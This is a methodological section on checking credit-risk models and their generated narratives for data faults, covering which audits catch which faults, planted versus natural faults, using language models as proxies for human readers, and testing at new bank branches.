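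### Which check catches which fault

The table applies the main checks to faults described earlier. Its entries are inferred from how each fault works, not from an experiment. "Use only" means the check shows that the model uses a feature, but not that using it is a mistake.

| Fault | Text against attribution | Model rerun on altered inputs | Shuffled labels | Audit of the records | Test at a new site |
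|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reverses a sign | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Narratives sound certain about any model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paper form stands in for the branch | No | Use only | No | If someone recorded the branch | If paper forms are common at safe branches there |
| Payday effect presented as a reason for refusal | No | Use only | No | Yes | No |
| Random errors in the labels | No | No | No | Yes | If the labels there are right |
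| Renters' repaid loans marked as defaults | No | Use only | No | Yes | If the labels there are right |
| Later payments used as features | No | Use only | No | Yes | Yes, with new applications |
| Wrong code table | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An audit covers the most faults, but it requires several separate checks. Someone has to compare the labels with payment records, find out when the bank knew each value, check the codes against the original documents and test whether each feature is related to the outcome on its own. The last test would show that the payday effect only cancels noise. The table has no column for lay readers because nobody has measured which of these faults they can detect from a narrative.

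### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to notice than a natural one, because researchers tend to plant a single strong pattern, while real records can contain several weak ones that overlap. No study appears to have directly compared how well people detect the two kinds, so the protocol should include weaker faults and some natural ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) shows how to work with faults that occur naturally in the data, using a model that predicts the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases from their text. Human annotators marked the test cases in which some phrase gave away the result, and the researchers compared the model's performance on those cases and the rest. A bank could divide its old applications in a similar way, but someone would first have to recognise the giveaway.

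The German Credit data contain another naturally occurring fault for which the correct answer is known. Researchers could train one model and write two sets of narratives, one using the 1994 code table and the other using the corrected table. Some readers would read that a "critical" credit history had lowered an applicant's risk, and others that repaying all earlier loans on time had lowered it. The model and the SHAP values would be identical, so any difference in the faults readers reported would come from the wording. This study is also a proposal, and it would cost little because the data and both tables are public.

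### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Recruiting nearly 1,000 people for every new prompt would be expensive, but language models could do some of the early testing. Kenny and colleagues compared 14 of them with people in adapted versions of five earlier studies of explanations. They checked whether each language model ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people did, which is easier than matching people's scores. In the adapted EXMOS experiment, 12 of the 14 tended towards the human order, but only five did so clearly enough to rule out chance.

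Kenny and colleagues also give a condition under which the order is sure to be right:

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Here *μ* is people's average result with a type of explanation, and *ε* is how far the language model's result is from it. Suppose people detect 30% of faults with a chart and 25% with a narrative. If the language model overestimates the first figure by 10 points and the second by 18, it gets 40% and 43%, and the bank would wrongly choose the narrative. Language models could easily make such uneven errors, since their training data includes a great deal about confounds and they may respond to fluent text differently from people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement tests with people. The models would be useful for finding planted faults that are far too easy or too hard before human readers take part.

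### Audits and tests at new sites

Even if a tool did well with human readers, that would show only that its letters expose the faults researchers planted. The bank's own records might contain other faults, and a test on more loans from the same branches would miss them.

The bank therefore still needs to audit its records. Programs can help with part of this. *UNMASK*, for example, gives a short justification for each suspicious pattern it proposes in a collection of texts, which makes the patterns easier for a person to review. But somebody has to ask the staff how they recorded the outcomes.

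A test at a new site needs less inside knowledge. Suppose the bank tried the paper-form model at a third branch, where 10% of both paper and online applicants default. The model would predict a default rate of 23% for one group and 7% for the other. The bank could see the error once those loans had been repaid or had defaulted, but it would have to lend to some applicants the model would refuse.
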